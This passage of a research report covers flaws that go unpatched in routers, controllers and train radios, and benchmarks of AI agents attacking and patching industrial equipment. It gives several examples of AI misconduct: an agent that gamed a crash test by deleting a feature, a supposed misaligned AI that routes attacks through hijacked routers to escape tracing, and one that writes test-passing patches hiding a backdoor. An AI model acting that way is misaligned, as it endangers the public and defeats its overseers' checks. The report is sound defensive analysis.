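Makers also leave flaws unpatched in devices they still support. Of the 312 vulnerable models, 139 still had support when the exploit became public, and 109 of those never got a patch or a warning for it. A smaller study by NetRise, which sells firmware analysis, found 24 wireless products with a flaw that had been public since 2014, in firmware released on average 7.7 years later, Tom's Hardware reports. Makers had patched only four of them, and 13 of the others were still under support, according to TechNadu's *Decade-Old Pixie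 Dust Exploit Risk Persists in Modern Wireless Firmware, Report Says*. NetRise chose products that had the flaw, so its figures don't show how common the flaw is.

Makers also reuse code, so ignoring an old model can leave a new one exposed. In the tests by Tay and colleagues, 13 of the exploits that worked on unsupported models also worked on supported ones. For one Netgear flaw, the team counted 15 models reported or shown to be vulnerable. Netgear patched one and declined to patch six because they were past the end of support. An attacker could try the published exploit on all 15 models, including five that an owner would not have found in Netgear's notice.

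People also keep finding new ways to attack a device model after its maker ends support. In the same data, 328 of the 467 working combinations of model and exploit were discovered after support ended, and the rate of discovery slowed only after three or four years.

### Flaws in read-only code

Some flaws cannot be patched even if every company in the chain cooperates, such as those in the start-up program that many processors keep in read-only memory. This program usually checks that the next piece of software comes from the maker. Because later checks depend on the program, the maker builds it so that nobody, including the maker, can alter it.

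In September 2019 a researcher disclosed a flaw in this start-up code that affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Someone holding one of these phones could use the flaw to run software that Apple had not approved. Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold. Phones with Apple's next generation of chip, starting with the iPhone XS in 2018, did not have it.

The risk to most owners was small, because an attacker had to connect a cable to the phone, and restarting the phone removed the unapproved software. A similar flaw in a controller inside a locked substation would be exploitable for the life of the chip but hard to reach. The flaw would be more dangerous if an attacker could trigger it over a network or tamper with the device before delivery.

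### A car recall and a train radio

Flaws in cars can be repaired quickly when one company is clearly responsible. In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a moving Jeep from miles away through its mobile connection. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Owners had to install new software from a USB stick or visit a dealer, but the mobile carrier also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected drivers who did neither.

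American freight trains have a weakness that nobody fixed for 20 years. A device at the back of the train reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes when the driver sends a command. The radio protocol does not authenticate the sender. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that, with every version of the protocol, an attacker could send brake commands that stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

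Someone first reported the flaw to the Association of American Railroads (AAR) in 2005, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. Neil Smith found it independently in 2012 and spent several years trying to get it fixed with help from a predecessor of CISA. Smith says the AAR wanted real-world proof instead of laboratory results, and getting it would have meant interfering with the brakes of an actual train. The dispute became public in 2016, and the AAR called the claims inaccurate. Eric Reuter found the flaw again in 2018 and presented it at a security conference. Smith resubmitted the findings in 2024, and CISA published its warning in July 2025.

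Smith and CISA disagree about how dangerous the flaw is. Smith says an attacker could shut down the national railway system from a long distance with equipment costing less than $500. A CISA official told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, and that widespread attacks would be hard without many people across the country. CISA knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. If the official is right, an AI working from a data centre would also struggle, because the flaw can't be exploited over the internet and the AI would need people or radio equipment near the trains.

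The delay had more to do with organisation than engineering. Several manufacturers make the devices, but the AAR maintains the protocol, and a manufacturer that changed only its own product would have sold a device that could not communicate with the others. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it plans no software fix. The railways expect to replace or upgrade about 70,000 devices, starting in 2026.

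### Old routers as targets and as cover

An attacker can use a router to get at the traffic that passes through it and the network behind it, and also to attack someone else. An intruder who sends traffic through a hijacked home router looks like an ordinary customer of a local internet provider. The FBI (2026) calls this arrangement a residential proxy.

Criminals break into routers that no longer receive patches and sell access to them. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warned of this and said that routers from 2010 or earlier were probably among the targets. Police appear to have seized the web domains of two services that sold this access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026 the FBI announced the takedown of another, SocksEscort, which it believes had sold access to about 369,000 devices since 2020. The FBI did not say how many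 of those devices were past the end of support.

States use the same kind of cover. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to China, hid behind a network of hijacked routers while it broke into American infrastructure. The vast majority were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer supported, according to the Justice Department. In remarks republished by the American Hospital Association, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the network had helped China hide while targeting communications, energy, transport and water. A different Chinese group controlled more than 200,000 consumer devices, including routers, cameras and video recorders, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

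Russian agencies have been more interested in the data passing through routers. In April 2026 the FBI warned that Russian military intelligence had broken into small-office routers indiscriminately, collected passwords and emails, and then picked out the victims connected with the military, government or critical infrastructure.

On 13 July 2026, 19 agencies from 13 countries warned about a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. The unit has broken into network equipment in sectors including energy, communications and health care, according to the NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026). Security companies' names for the unit include Berserk Bear and Dragonfly, the group whose infrastructure overlapped with that of the attackers in Poland. The FBI had earlier warned that the unit had copied the settings of thousands of American network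 devices, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *FBI warns Russian cyber actors targeting US critical infrastructure*.

The FSB unit has used a flaw from 2008 that affects only Cisco equipment that is no longer supported. But the unit mainly looks for devices with default or easily guessed credentials, and only occasionally exploits a software flaw. Its campaign is therefore better evidence that owners neglect their routers than that the routers can't be fixed.

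A misaligned AI could use old routers in both ways. For example, it could send commands to a waterworks through a hijacked router, so that they appeared to come from a house in the same town. Blocking foreign addresses would not stop this, and investigators would have to trace the traffic back through a device whose owner probably keeps no records. Cutting off that router would achieve little if the AI controlled thousands of others.

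To break up Volt Typhoon's network, the FBI got court permission to send commands to hundreds of infected routers and delete the malicious software, SecurityWeek reports. The routers stayed open to reinfection, according to OCCRP, and authorities urged owners to replace them.

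## How well can AI systems attack this equipment today?

The best AI models can break into a hardened simulated company network without human help. AI agents have also taken control of real industrial controllers in a laboratory and held a simulated plant in an abnormal state. These tests mostly left out the operators and separate safety equipment that protect a real plant, so they mainly show what an AI can do without those defenses.

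To cause physical harm through a PLC, an attacker has to enter the owner's network, find a route to the controller, learn to communicate with it, and push the process into a dangerous state and keep it there. Each test of an AI system covers only some of these steps, and most let the AI skip the earlier ones.

### Getting through the office network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to The Decoder, and a model has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the control equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. The model got stuck in the IT part, so its failure provides little evidence about how well it can attack controllers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5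 failed in the same part.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The same version took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. AISI estimates that the takeover would take a human 20 hours.

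Both simulations were easy targets because the model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. Unlike the earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in. In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the typical costs:

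| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Several conditions made the task easier for the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and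 the software lacked patches released since September.

The lack of defenders may matter most. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found it hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol (52% success versus 51%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI's and Irregular's results don't necessarily conflict, because the two organizations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened".

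Zero Energy is also simpler than most real networks. Zorz notes that it has no cloud services, no real users and no "legacy clutter". A utility's network often has a lot of old equipment, which would probably give an intruder more ways in.

In April, models could not get past the office network in Cooling Tower. By December, the best models could get through a much stronger office network, though Zero Energy did not test their skill against PLCs.

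### Controlling a simulated plant

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn access to a controller into a physical effect. It used four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. A computer simulated a process, such as filling a tank or heating a liquid, and sent sensor readings to the PLC. The computer then updated the simulated process in response to the PLC's commands, so an agent could see the effects of its actions without breaking anything.

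Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, limited readings and a harmful goal, such as an overfull tank. It was not told which protocol the controller used, how the control program worked or what each stored number did. It had an hour and up to 100 actions to reach the goal and hold it for 30 seconds. Five models each made three attempts at every combination of the four controllers and four processes, 240 runs in total.

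| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Changed any stored number | 141 |
| Changed a number that the process used | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents achieved the physical goal in 75 runs, or 31%. Most of the failed runs, 98 in all, ended before the agent had read any valid data. An agent that could read from a controller could almost always write to it, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a number that the process used but did not sustain the intended effect. The process still became abnormal for at least five seconds in 40 of those runs.

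Success rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15 of theirs. GPT-5.5 changed a relevant number in 40 runs and reached the goal in 38 of them, so the simulated physics was barely an obstacle for the best model in the study. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

GPT-5.5 was not fully reliable, however. It succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only nine.

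More complicated processes were harder to control. Agents that changed a relevant number reached the goal in 25 of 34 runs with a single tank, but in only 11 of 33 runs with four linked tanks, where they had to overfill one tank while keeping another about half full. A refinery has far more interacting parts than any of the four simulations.

When Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs and gave the agents extra readings from the process, the number of successes rose from 38 to 57. An intruder who could see the data on a plant's operator screens might have a similar advantage.

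An attack could succeed in this test without causing damage. In the single-tank task, for example, the agent had to raise the level above 85%, while the control program's overfill protection started at 90%. No operators were present to notice the rising level. The protective logic was also part of the program under attack, whereas a plant with dangerous processes would normally have a separate safety system. The study did not measure damage to equipment or effects on a whole plant.

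### Why the starting point matters

The agents in PLCBench started with a network connection to the controller. This is realistic for the thousands of Rockwell controllers that Forescout found open to the internet, but an attacker targeting a controller behind a firewall must first get through the firewall. If an AI did that in one of every ten attempts and then matched GPT-5.5's 79% success rate against the controllers, it would succeed in about 8% of attempts overall.

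Multiplying the results of Zero Energy and PLCBench would not give a realistic overall success rate. The tests used different models, and neither included human defenders or the connection between a company's office network and its controllers. Cooling Tower combines office systems with control equipment, but its network is small and undefended.

### Does unusual equipment still protect its owner?

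Two waterworks may have controllers from different makers with different protocols. Even if their controllers are the same model, the stored number that starts a pump at one plant may open a valve at the other. These differences have helped protect small utilities, because a human attacker has to study each site separately.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky expects this protection to weaken. The company reasons that industrial firms are asking public AI models for help with technical problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge those models accumulate. That would depend on developers training their models on those conversations. But an AI may not need such knowledge in advance, because the agents in PLCBench worked out much of what they needed by experimenting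 with the controller.

Unfamiliar equipment hindered those agents. They read valid data in 118 of 120 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi ones. Variety made it harder for the agents to communicate with a controller, but not to misuse it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues also ran 60 tests on a software controller that used one common protocol for every process. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60, compared with 137 of 240 runs on the real controllers. Once they had done so, they reached the physical goal about as often in both groups, at 50% and 55%.

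This comparison is imperfect because the researchers replaced the real controllers with software at the same time as they switched to a single protocol. They also had only one controller for each of the four protocols, so something about the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi devices other than their protocols may have caused the difficulty.

The variety of equipment protected best against the weaker models. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read any data from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, and GPT-5.5 achieved the physical goal in 15 of its 24 runs on them. Many of the failed runs on the Beckhoff controller ended because the agent had used all 100 actions it was allowed, a limit a real attacker would not have. The researchers call such obstacles "eroding friction rather than durable security boundaries".

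Specialised software can remove much of the difficulty. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving digital substations, where the devices that protect and control the power lines exchange messages over a network. In 30 tasks the models had to interpret configuration files, and in another 30 they had to analyse recorded network traffic. The other 21 involved live simulated devices. For example, a model might have to open a circuit breaker.

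On the live tasks, GPT-5.1 succeeded 60% of the time with general-purpose tools and 98% of the time with tools built for substation protocols. Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download, improved from 26% to 82%. Once someone has built these tools, every copy of an AI can use them. The tasks were much narrower than a real attack, though, and the models did worst on tasks meant to have a large physical effect, such as weakening protection against excess current. Keppler and colleagues used models that are now out of date, so their results probably understate what current models can do.

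### Moving an exploit to another controller

Variety has also protected this equipment, because an exploit written for one controller often fails on a slightly different model. In September 2026, Forescout reported an experiment in which its researchers used AI to try to adapt a working exploit for a known flaw from one WAGO controller to a similar model. They had neither the source code nor the usual tools for seeing inside the device as it ran.

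The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI fees. These figures exclude the earlier work of confirming that the second controller had the flaw. A researcher also had to steer the AI away from dead ends and help it analyse the device's firmware. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

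The experiment involved one exploit, one new target and Claude models that Anthropic has since surpassed, so it is weak evidence about how much AI helps. It does show that the difficulty lay in finding out why the exploit was failing. Once the AI had done that, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes. Better models might diagnose such failures faster, and copies of a model could each work on a different controller.

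AI is already making it cheaper to find new flaws in similar equipment. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports newly discovered weaknesses in the embedded software that critical infrastructure uses.

The researchers then asked the AI to extend the exploit so they could control the device remotely. The AI overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory, and the controller never worked again. This result would not help an attacker who wanted to keep control of the device, but it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop a pump. Forescout thinks the more immediate danger is an AI agent that has permission to work on industrial equipment and damages it by mistake.

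Variety still limits how far a single attack can spread. The water attacks of July 2026 are a warning about uniformity, since contractors had set up several of the victims' networks in similar ways. But buying from many makers may provide less variety than it appears to. The flaw in the WAGO controllers, like the URGENT/11 flaws, was in networking software that other makers also use. Unusual equipment may delay an AI attacker, but that is a poor reason to buy it, partly because the owner has to find staff or contractors who understand it.

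### Planning an attack

The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on attack planning, without having them attack anything. The researchers gave each model information about an industrial target and asked it to plan the steps needed to reach a particular objective. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

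Three other models that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the weaker ones failed because they lacked skill, refused to help or had some other problem. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming the owners of industrial equipment. Its results are most useful as evidence that models know a lot about attacking such equipment. PLCBench is a better guide to whether they can use that knowledge, because a plan that looks correct may fail when the controller or the process behaves unexpectedly.

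The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36% of Frenos's tests, and the best American downloadable model in 5%. According to AISI, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on hacking tasks in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that this comparison predates the large improvements of spring 2026, which developers of downloadable models may or may not be able to match.

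### AI in real attacks

In August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts looked like legitimate monitoring software but could read and change a controller's data and program. The agencies said the attackers searched for poorly protected controllers open to the internet. The targets included old and current product ranges in sectors such as manufacturing, energy, water and chemicals.

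The agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory reports no damage. It says AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts, but gives no figures. The attackers relied on known flaws, default settings and publicly available software, so AI seems to have made a familiar kind of attack easier to prepare.

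AI played a larger role in an earlier intrusion in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker targeted nine Mexican government organisations and a water utility, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*. The industrial security company Dragos examined the January intrusion at the utility, which provides water and drainage in Monterrey. In a report published on 6 May, Dragos called Anthropic's Claude "the primary technical executor of the intrusion", according to Claw Times. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT models.

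Dragos found that Claude had identified the utility's industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. A person had started the attack, so this is not a case of misaligned AI, but it suggests that an agent with a broad goal inside a utility's network could find the control equipment by itself. The same might happen in an accidental attack by an agent pursuing a narrow task. Recognising a control system is much easier than operating one, so the finding is not evidence that Claude could have taken over the pumps.

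### Cost and expertise

According to Ampyx Cyber, CISA believes that AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. The public evidence mostly supports this. The agents in PLCBench used the controllers' ordinary functions, as human attackers did in Poland and the United States. The scripts aimed at Siemens controllers exploited known weaknesses. Zero Energy is a partial exception. Zorz reports that the models did original security research and devised new techniques to get through.

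Greater speed and scale could still matter a great deal. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, attacking 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, which could make even small utilities worth attacking.

AI's hacking abilities are also improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than this trend predicted, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt. The estimate covers IT skills, so skill at attacking industrial equipment may not have grown at the same rate.

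### From control to lasting harm

An AI trying to cause a particular kind of physical damage would still face obstacles that the tests barely measured. It would need to understand how the plant's equipment fits together, get past any separate safety system and keep the process in a dangerous state while operators tried to correct it. Thirty seconds in a simulated tank is little evidence that an AI could do all this. Even the human attackers who stopped a turbine in Poland first explored the plant for a week.

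Disrupting this equipment takes much less skill. The attackers who locked American water utilities out of their controllers in July 2026 did not need to understand how a town's pumps worked. Forescout's AI permanently disabled a controller by accident.

The best models are probably already skilled enough to disrupt a waterworks whose controller is open to the internet and accepts commands from anyone. Causing an explosion at a well-protected chemical plant would be much harder, and no public test has shown that an AI can do it.

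## What can defensive AI repair, and where does it stop?

The skills that let an AI break into a network can also help a defender secure it. Defensive AI finds flaws, writes fixes, watches networks or responds to attacks. It is already very good at finding flaws and fairly good at writing patches. But a patch protects a pump controller only after someone has tested it, certified it where safety rules require that, delivered it to the owner and installed it. There is much less evidence that AI speeds up those later stages.

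### Finding flaws and writing patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

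The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C. Six is a small sample, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. A weakness in C would matter, though, because much of the firmware in embedded devices is written in it.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That average covers more than repairs, because a task could also be proving that a flaw existed or assessing a bug report, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing in the final, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single system would presumably cost less, since all seven worked on the same code. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to try their systems on important open-source software,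 and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Newer models find flaws much faster than people can deal with them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to check their own software. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not say how many the partners had fixed. It wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the AI found.

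Anthropic gives fuller figures for its own search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) reports these totals as of 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports went out without outside review and some of those may be false alarms.

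Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Companies that used a related Anthropic product on their own code were faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The makers of industrial controllers also own their code, so they might patch at a similar pace for products they still support.

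Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was withholding details. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed list, although its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data. This gap in ratings suggests that a count based on an AI's ratings will overstate the danger.

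Dragos, which sells OT security and has joined Glasswing, says that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on IT systems. Companies that supply or run OT were annoyed at missing the first round, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic extended the project to power, water, health care and communications in June.

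### Patches that only hide the flaw

A common way to test a patch is to repeat the input that crashed the program and check that it no longer crashes. An AI can pass this test without repairing the flaw. One AI agent stopped a crash in a program that analyses network traffic by deleting the entire feature that contained the fault.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, gave 11 AI agents a stricter test, which was to repair 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. On an older set of tasks, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' published fix, which suggests that the models remembered it from training. The researchers therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. They then checked whether each patch stopped related inputs from triggering the same flaw, and whether the program still handled ordinary inputs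 correctly.

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but fully solved only 45.3%. The results for four of them show where patches failed:

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Also stopped related crashes | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, the winner of DARPA's contest | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
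| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

The agents' most common mistake was to add a check where the program crashed instead of correcting the earlier error that caused the crash. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

These figures probably understate what AI can do now. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was far from the crash, which makes them harder to repair, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. However, even strict tests miss some bad patches. When the researchers examined patches by hand, they found that about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that had passed every test left part of the flaw open. They also cite *SoK* (2026), a review of DARPA's contest, which found that 16% to 38% of patches from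 the winning team and Claude Code were wrong despite passing all the automatic checks.

A bad patch can do more harm in a controller than in a web server. If a web server rejects a valid request, the user can try again, but a controller that rejects a valid reading might leave a pump off. Unlike the researchers, engineers testing a new patch also have no correct version of the program to compare it with.

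Testing would be even harder if the AI writing the patch were misaligned. Shen and colleagues looked for mistakes, not sabotage. An AI that wanted to keep a way into a controller could write a patch that passed every test its developers were likely to run.

### Programs without source code

The agents in PatchBench had the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The owner of an old controller normally has only the compiled program, which is that text translated into instructions for the processor. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the source code may no longer exist.

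Researchers in DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme developed ways to make small changes directly to a compiled program, even without the source code or the tools used to build it. Keeping the changes small makes it easier to show that the rest of the program still works as before. But the owner can't load the altered program onto a device that accepts only firmware approved by its maker.

In 2023 Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos presented ICSPatch, a method for repairing a PLC without restarting it. It locates a flaw by tracing how data moves through the control program, then changes the running program in the controller's memory. In tests on 24 control programs that contained flaws, it located every flaw and produced patches that added very little delay to the controller's work.

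This could help a plant that cannot stop for updates, but it was tested on synthetic programs and is far from routine use by operators. ICSPatch repairs only the control program, not the controller's firmware or protocol, so it would not have corrected the flaw in Rockwell's authentication or stopped a stranger from changing the settings of a controller that accepts commands from anyone.

### Certification, delivery and installation

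Neither DARPA's contest nor PatchBench covered certification. AI could run more of the tests that an updated infusion pump needs, or draft the documents, but a person at the manufacturer still has to accept responsibility if the pump gives the wrong dose. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint similarly expects AI to leave some "human limitations of trust and responsibility" in place in OT.

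Fixes can also be slow to reach users. Anthropic counts an open-source flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but cautions that users may not have installed it. A fix for software inside a router still has to pass through the chip maker, the manufacturer and the brand.

Owners then have to install the patch, and Armis' figures for URGENT/11 suggest that few had done so after 17 months. AI can help owners list their devices and work out which patches apply, but it cannot give a waterworks a spare pump to run while the main one is out of service for patching.

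An AI agent could in principle install updates itself. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on AI agents that do security work and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is firmly limited or whose behaviour people can audit. Owners have good reason to be cautious about letting such an agent change a working controller, because the AI in Forescout's experiment permanently disabled one by accident.

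In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson built simple mathematical models of how people discover flaws and of the race between patching and exploiting them. They changed the inputs to represent possible advances in AI. The models estimate what would happen if AI sped up a particular stage, not how likely AI is to do so.

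Lohn and Jackson found that finding vulnerabilities faster could help attackers more than defenders. They also found that automating exploit writing helped attackers more than automating patch writing helped defenders. But installing patches faster could have a larger effect than either kind of automation.

Writing patches faster helps little when installation is slow. Suppose a manufacturer takes 14 days to write a patch and a plant takes another 300 days to install it. If AI cuts the writing time to one day, the total wait falls from 314 days to 301, a drop of about 4%. If the plant halves its installation time instead, the wait falls to 164 days. For an unpatchable controller the wait never ends, so speeding up the earlier stages makes no difference.

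### Patches that expose older products

A patch for a supported product can also make older equipment less safe. An attacker can compare the software before and after the patch to learn what was wrong with it, and experts told Alspach that AI can help with this. Owners of the supported product can install the patch, but owners of an older product with the same code have no patch to install, and attackers now know where to look for the flaw.

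Shared software makes this problem common. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a program library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have used it to impersonate a trusted website. The maintainers have released a fix, which makes supported devices safer, but some devices are presumably too old to receive it. The discovery gave attackers a new, permanent flaw to exploit in those devices, at least where the flawed feature is in use.

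Keeping such patches secret would be a poor solution, because supported devices need them and an attacker with a capable AI might find the flaw anyway. Makers could instead check their unsupported models for the same flaw and name the affected ones, so that owners know to disconnect or replace them. Tay and colleagues found that router makers often fail to do this.

Even owners of supported equipment may not have enough time to patch a flaw before it becomes public. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch is available, whichever comes first. This schedule is reasonable for a web browser that updates itself, but a refinery that must wait eleven months for its next shutdown to install the patch would spend most of that time with a publicly known flaw.

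This danger is smaller for equipment that is insecure by design. Attackers already know that many old controllers obey any well-formed command, so a newly discovered coding error adds little to what they can do.

### Rehearsing attacks on a model waterworks

AI can also help defenders test protections around equipment they cannot repair. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to re-create cyberattacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. Researchers gave instructions in ordinary language, and Claude carried out the steps with tools they had prepared. PNNL estimates that this cut the time needed to re-create an attack from weeks to three hours, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

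That saving is an estimate, not a timed comparison with human experts, and Anthropic has an interest in publicising it. But PNNL did the work in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have far surpassed.

The exercise lets defenders change a setting, run the same attack again and see whether the change stopped it, though it did not repair anything itself. This could be especially valuable for unpatchable equipment, which depends on compensating controls such as a filter in front of the device. But a small waterworks has no model plant to practice on, and rehearsing an attack on the pumps that supply the town would be dangerous.

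### Help for utilities

Small utilities often lack the staff to use any of these tools. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a channel for infrastructure operators, the US government and AI companies to work together on patching flaws. It also directed agencies to help local utilities and rural hospitals get AI security tools, according to S&P Global. But *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had less capacity to help them itself because the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff and funding.

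After the water attacks in July, the White House began a pilot in Texas called Project Watershed 250. It gives water providers security resources from the government and private companies (Coker, 2026, *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure*). The pilot will last six months and could lead to a national programme (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). By 10 September, officials were already calling it a national blueprint (Geller, 2026, *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*) and planning to extend it to other sectors (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*).

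The AI companies mainly offer their models. OpenAI's Daybreak for America gives water systems, electricity providers and local governments access to its models, and a pilot trains state and local security staff to use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Model access helps most with finding and understanding flaws, so a utility that already knows its controller is insecure may gain little from finding more flaws in it.

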